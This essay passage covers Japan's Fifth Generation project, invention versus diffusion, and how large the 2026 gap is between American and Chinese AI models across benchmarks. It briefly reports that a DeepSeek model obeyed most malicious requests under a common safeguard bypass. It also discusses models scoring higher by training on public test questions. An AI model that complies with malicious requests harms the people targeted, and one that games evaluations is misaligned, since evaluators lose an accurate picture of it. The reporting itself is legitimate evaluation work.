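DARPA's programme alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project it was partly a response to. These sums don't measure the cost of misjudging Japan, because each programme had other aims. DARPA wanted military systems such as a self-driving vehicle, and European governments were also worried about American computer companies.

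### What the project delivered

By 1992 ICOT and its partner companies had built five types of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. They had also written an operating system and a programming language, KL1, for the machines. The applications included a system for legal reasoning and a theorem prover, MGTP, that settled open questions in algebra. The machines came close to the lower end of the speed target.

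The Fifth Generation machines did not converse, translate freely or reason about everyday matters, and there was no commercial market for them. Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* in June 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's trade ministry would give its software away.

Ordinary computers had improved too quickly for specialized ones to keep their advantage. If the speed of ordinary processors doubles every 18 months, it rises about a hundredfold in ten years. A specialized machine that was a hundred times as fast at the start of a ten-year project would have no advantage by the end, unless its designers kept improving it at the same rate. Customers could also run existing software on ordinary machines.

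The parallel design also required programmers to write for themselves the kind of search that Prolog, the best-known logic language, provides automatically. When one rule fails, Prolog goes back and tries another. KL1 instead commits to the first rule whose conditions hold, which makes it much easier to share work among processors.

Several participants defended the project in essays that Ehud Shapiro and David H. D. Warren edited for *Communications of the ACM* in 1993. The project had produced working parallel machines with usable software, which few laboratories had at the time. ICOT also brought Japanese researchers into international computer science, and its engineers took their experience back to their companies.

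These achievements are real, so it is unfair to call the project worthless. It is hard to judge whether they were worth $400 million without knowing what the same people would otherwise have done. They do little to support the forecast of a Japanese lead in AI, because trained engineers and parallel machines did not produce one in the following decade. Most of the field turned to statistical methods, which learn patterns from data instead of relying on hand-written rules.

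### Invention and diffusion

Even if ICOT had met every target, Japan would have gained little unless its offices and factories had then adopted the machines. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) that assessments of national power regularly neglect this step. He distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions throughout its economy. An assessment based on invention will overrate a country that is much better at inventing than at spreading inventions.

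Ding uses the early postwar Soviet Union as one example. Its satellites and large scientific workforce led many observers to expect rapid long-term growth, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods. Soviet engineers were among the pioneers of continuous casting, which saves energy by turning molten steel directly into slabs. Yet by the late 1980s, Soviet mills cast less than a fifth of their steel this way, while Japanese mills cast more than nine-tenths.

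His contrasting example is the United States in the late nineteenth century. European scientists made more of the leading discoveries, but American companies spread new machinery and methods widely, and the country's economy overtook its rivals.

By the 1980s, Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that how widely businesses used computers mattered more than leading in these products. The United States trained more software engineers and computerized more of its economy, and Japan did not overtake it. This case and the steel example are both reasons not to judge a country by its best products, since Japan was excellent at spreading one technology and slower with another.

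Ding sorted indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries, into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China ranked about 14th on average for invention and 47th for diffusion. He concludes that assessments based on patents, papers and leading companies exaggerate China's prospects for long-term growth.

Critics can reply that the result depends on which indicators are used to measure diffusion. Ranking countries by internet use lowers the position of a country with a large rural population, even if its factories adopt new machines quickly. China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, and electric cars have spread there faster than in most rich countries. A low average rank can therefore hide very fast diffusion in some industries.

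Ding's argument is about long-term economic growth, and diffusion matters less for some other questions. The Soviet Union needed only a few atomic bombs to change the military balance, however slowly its steel mills modernized. An analyst who wants to know whether a rival can build one dangerous weapon should still look mainly at the rival's best laboratories.

### Why famous errors are a biased sample

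Historians write about intelligence failures because they had consequences or make good stories. They seldom write about a correct estimate that led to an uneventful decision. If 20 of 200 assessments are wrong, and writers make ten of the wrong ones famous but only two of the correct ones, then 83% of the famous assessments are wrong, compared with 10% of all the assessments.

The Cold War cases also include successes. The first Western assessment of the MiG-25 was right about its speed, and the American estimate of September 1961 gave a range for the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1963 that included the true figure. A fair count would have to include these successes and the many routine reports on radars, tanks and factories that nobody has compared with later evidence.

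No systematic study was found of how often governments judge a rival's technology correctly. The nearest substitute is research on intelligence forecasts in general. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not, and they erred mainly by being underconfident. But most of the forecasts were about political and military events whose outcomes would soon be known, whereas an estimate of a secret weapon can go unchecked for years. The study is therefore weak evidence about technology assessments, though it counts against assuming that intelligence analysts are usually wrong.

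## American and Chinese models in 2026: how large the gap is

In October 2026 the ranking company Artificial Analysis replaced its main index with a new version. The gap between the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. Other evaluators measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, and their estimates also depend on the method.

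### Version 5 of the index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5, which has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%:

- *Knowledge work:* office projects with thousands of source files, tasks across several business programs, and questions about long documents.
- *Coding:* changes to open-source software and tasks on a computer's command line.
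- *Science:* scientific work on the command line and research problems in physics.
- *General:* factual recall, with a penalty for invented answers, and hard academic questions.

Artificial Analysis has been moving towards private test sets to make its index harder to game. In September, the company announced that private tasks or answers made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2, twice the share in version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 raised this to 45%, according to a company post archived by The Code. The share in version 5 is 60%, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the launch, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

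Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both version 4.3 and version 5. Between the two versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, the score that Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page now shows, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from 46 to 30.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly. An earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 57 in July but 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, which uses a later version. To track progress over time, the company now publishes a separate Progress Index, which, like Epoch's index, estimates model ability and test difficulty together.

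### Chinese, open-weight and released

The 12-point gap is between a closed American model and an open-weight Chinese one. American companies release open-weight models too, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed, but people often treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same category because the strongest open-weight models in 2026 have been Chinese.

A developer may also release a model's weights after the model has been scored. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights later. Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on 28 October, and the weights appeared on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For that week, the best model anyone could download scored 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5. The gap shrank to 12 points when Moonshot released the weights, although no model had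 improved.

The same question affects the index's history:

| 2026 | Best closed model | Best open model with released weights | Best open model with promised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | |
| April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | |
| July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | Kimi K3, 57 |
| 28 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 32 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |

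The January scores come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the April scores from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). For July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the scores of Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives that of GLM-5.2. The July gap was 9 points if only models with released weights are counted, and 3 points if Kimi K3 is included.

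### Why Kimi's score fell

IT之家 attributes the change to training on public tests, and argues that scores gained this way shrank once the questions were private. This explanation is plausible because such contamination had already inflated coding scores on SWE-bench Verified. Moonshot's published results for Kimi and Opus, which appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, allow a rough check.

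The amount a test adds to Opus's lead is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight. Opus leads by 25.2 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, so that test adds 3.8 points. AA-Briefcase, the test of office projects, uses an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a share by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

| Test | Weight | Private | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to Opus's lead |
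|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Yes | 1,803 | 1,678 | 0.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business programs) | 5% | Yes | 69.5% | 73.3% | −0.2 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | No | 30.6% | 34.6% | −0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 10% | No | 66.4% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (science on the command line) | 15% | No | 63.3% | 38.1% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | No | 60.9% | 39.4% | 2.1 |
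| FrontierCode 2.0, AA-Omniscience and CritPt v2 | 40% | Yes | Not in Moonshot's table | Not in Moonshot's table | About 5.5, by subtraction |

Opus's average lead is about 14 points on the public tests and about 10 on the private ones. If the other model had mainly learned the public questions, Opus's lead should have been larger on the private tests. The calculation is approximate because it combines Moonshot's figures with Artificial Analysis' total. Artificial Analysis measured a wider gap on HLE-Diamond, 68% to 37%, which would increase the lead on the public tests.

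This doesn't rule out contamination. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but at version 0.1, so developers have probably had little time to train on it. Kimi could have benefited from practice on the older public tests that version 5 dropped. But the private share rose by only 15 percentage points from version 4.3, which is too little to be the whole explanation. For those 15 points alone to widen the gap by 9 points, Kimi would have had to lose 60 percentage points relative to Opus on that part of the tests.

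Opus still scored 58 on the new tests, so they were not harder for it on average, but they do spread models out more. IT之家 reports that the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and that GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled to 20. Contamination is an unlikely cause, because each comparison is between two settings of the same model.

If all gaps had grown in the same proportion, Kimi's 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points, which would account for at most a third of the actual increase. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's gap with Opus grew from 12 points to 28, and doubling would account for three-quarters of that increase.

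Longer agent runs do not explain Kimi's gap well, though they may matter for other models. Kimi came first on Artificial Analysis' own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. This is best treated as a tie with Opus, because the test has only 66 tasks and a standard error of nearly 6 points, and Opus is slightly ahead in Moonshot's figures. Kimi also scored higher than Opus on AutomationBench-AA and on SWE Marathon (51.7% to 46.3%), a coding test outside the index. A model that generally failed at long tasks would not get these results.

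The mix of subjects and the kinds of question within each subject fit the evidence better. Among the index's tests that appear in Moonshot's table, Kimi is furthest behind on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. The choice of tests within the categories must matter more than the change in science's weight, which rose from 20% to 25%. Even if Kimi trailed by 25 points in science and nowhere else, the increase would add only 1.25 points to the gap.

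Access to tools can also change which model leads. On the full version of HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), Opus leads 59.8% to 51.1% without tools, but Kimi leads 70.0% to 67.7% with them. Kimi seems to lack knowledge that it can often look up or work out with software. The index runs HLE-Diamond without tools.

Moonshot's table also shows how much the choice of tests can affect a comparison. It has results for both Kimi and Opus on 42 tests, and each model is ahead on 21. Five of the 42 are Moonshot's internal tests, and Kimi is ahead on all five. Without them, Opus leads 21 to 16.

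### An experiment to separate the explanations

Comparing versions 4.3 and 5 can't separate these causes, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions, their difficulty, the subjects and the share of private tests together. A better experiment would change one at a time:

1. Researchers write a new private question to match each public one in subject, difficulty and length. They check the match on people, or on models that finished training before the public questions appeared.
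2. They sort the tasks by subject and by how many steps a solution needs, so that there are short and long tasks in every subject.
3. They run every model on both sets with the same tools and the same spending limit.

Suppose Opus scores 70% on the public questions and 68% on the new ones, while Kimi scores 70% and 58%. Kimi's extra drop of 10 points would be good evidence that it was trained on the public questions or very similar ones. If both models instead dropped by 2 points, contamination could not explain the gap between them. The researchers could then check whether Kimi falls further behind on longer tasks within a subject, or whether its deficit depends on the subject regardless of task length.

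They could also give every model the same extra training before testing, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did with smaller models, but they would need Anthropic's help to do this with Opus 5.5.

### What private tests can't guarantee

Readers have to trust whoever runs a private test. Programmers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. If a similar share of the tasks in AA-Briefcase rejected good work, nobody outside Artificial Analysis could tell. The company has published a sample, AA-Briefcase-Lite, but that doesn't show whether the other tasks are sound.

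The choice of judges in AA-Briefcase also deserves an independent check. The test uses AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none from a Chinese developer. The company mixes them to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models, but this can't correct a preference that all three share. Regrading the same work with Kimi and DeepSeek as judges would show whether the choice matters. In any case, this test contributes less than a point of the 12-point gap.

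Testing a closed model also exposes private questions to its developer. Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to the developer's servers, as ARC Prize does with its Semi-Private games, and the developer could record them. The developer doesn't receive the answers but could pay experts to write some. An evaluator can run open-weight models on its own machines, so the risk is greater for closed models, which are mostly American. There is no evidence that any developer has done this with the index's questions, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect.

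### One model, 23 points apart

Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, a 23-point difference that is nearly twice the gap between Opus and Kimi. IT之家 reports that the highest setting cost an average of $10.04 per task, roughly ten times the $0.98 at the lowest.

At its lowest setting, Opus scores 11 points below Kimi's 46, so someone who compared the cheapest version of Opus with Kimi would conclude that China was ahead. The usual comparison uses each model's best setting, whatever it costs, which is of little help to a buyer who can spend only a dollar per task. Versions with the same score can also differ in speed. The standard Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 40.1 minutes per task, and a faster version takes 16.7.

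### A lag in months

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index. These points are not the same as Artificial Analysis' points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, if one model scores 50%, a model 8 points ahead of it would be expected to score 69%.

The gap in points is the best closed model's score minus the open model's score on the same day. The lag is the time since a closed model first scored as high as the open one. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* describes the lag as the horizontal distance between two curves on a chart of scores over time, while the gap is the vertical distance.

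Suppose a closed model scores 44 in April, and an open model reaches 44 in August, when no closed model has scored higher. The gap is zero and the lag is four months. If a company releases a closed model the next day that scores 56, the gap rises to 12 points but the lag is still four months. If nobody releases another model until November, the gap stays at 12 points while the lag grows to seven months.

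For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind it. Epoch's two averages, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, differ in the same way. The leading score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, four months of progress would be worth 5 points, and an 8-point gap would take more than six months to close.

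The estimated lag also depends on which closed model an open model is matched with. *How far behind are open models* measures when models pass fixed scores on benchmarks. In the discussion of the paper, a reader calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was either five months behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro or eight to nine months behind Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro, depending on which thresholds were counted. Models appear only every few weeks or months, so a small change in a score or threshold can move a lag estimate by several months.

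### Votes and real use

The gap between the countries is smaller in Arena votes than on the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Arena ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model in March and 1,449 for the best model from Alibaba, the highest-rated Chinese company it lists. At those ratings, Anthropic's model should get about 58% of the votes between the two. People asking short questions may not notice the weaknesses that Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond measure.

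Arena also ranks agents by signs of success and failure in real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, with data from more than 17,500 sessions.

### Government evaluations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found Kimi K3 far behind the leading models at cybersecurity. Both can be true. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, a lag of four to seven months means they can complete tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long as those the lagging models can complete.

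The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a more capable one. This is weak evidence, because a developer may have put less work into those subjects or held the model back on purpose. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre, the released version solves 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal security tests, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. A cybersecurity test of the released model therefore understates what Moonshot can build.

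The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran them on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some private. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

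CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation tested more than capability. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result matters to anyone deploying the model, but it measures how well the developers had trained their models to refuse, not which model is more capable.

CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. Its parent department promotes American technology, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to argue against relying on foreign AI. Other researchers can repeat the public benchmarks, because DeepSeek's weights are available, but they can't check the results on the private ones. All the models in that evaluation are now well out of date, so its results don't show how large the gap is in late 2026.

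### Chips, adoption and unreleased models

A comparison of two models doesn't measure how many copies each country can run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 estimates that its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Almost anyone may download the model, but running it requires far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

The supply of chips can matter more than a few points on an index. Suppose two countries have equally good models with the same cost curve as Opus 5.5, but one has ten times as much computing power to spend on the same number of tasks. That country could use the highest effort setting and score 23 points higher than the other, which would have only enough computing power for the lowest setting. It could also run more experiments to develop its next model.

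A small lag also doesn't mean that businesses in the two countries use AI equally well, which Ding argues matters more for long-term growth than the lag does. Kimi's open weights could help it spread both inside and outside China, so American companies may benefit from Chinese research without any measured gap narrowing.

The true lag could be longer or shorter than the lag between released models, depending on whether American or Chinese companies wait longer to release their strongest models.
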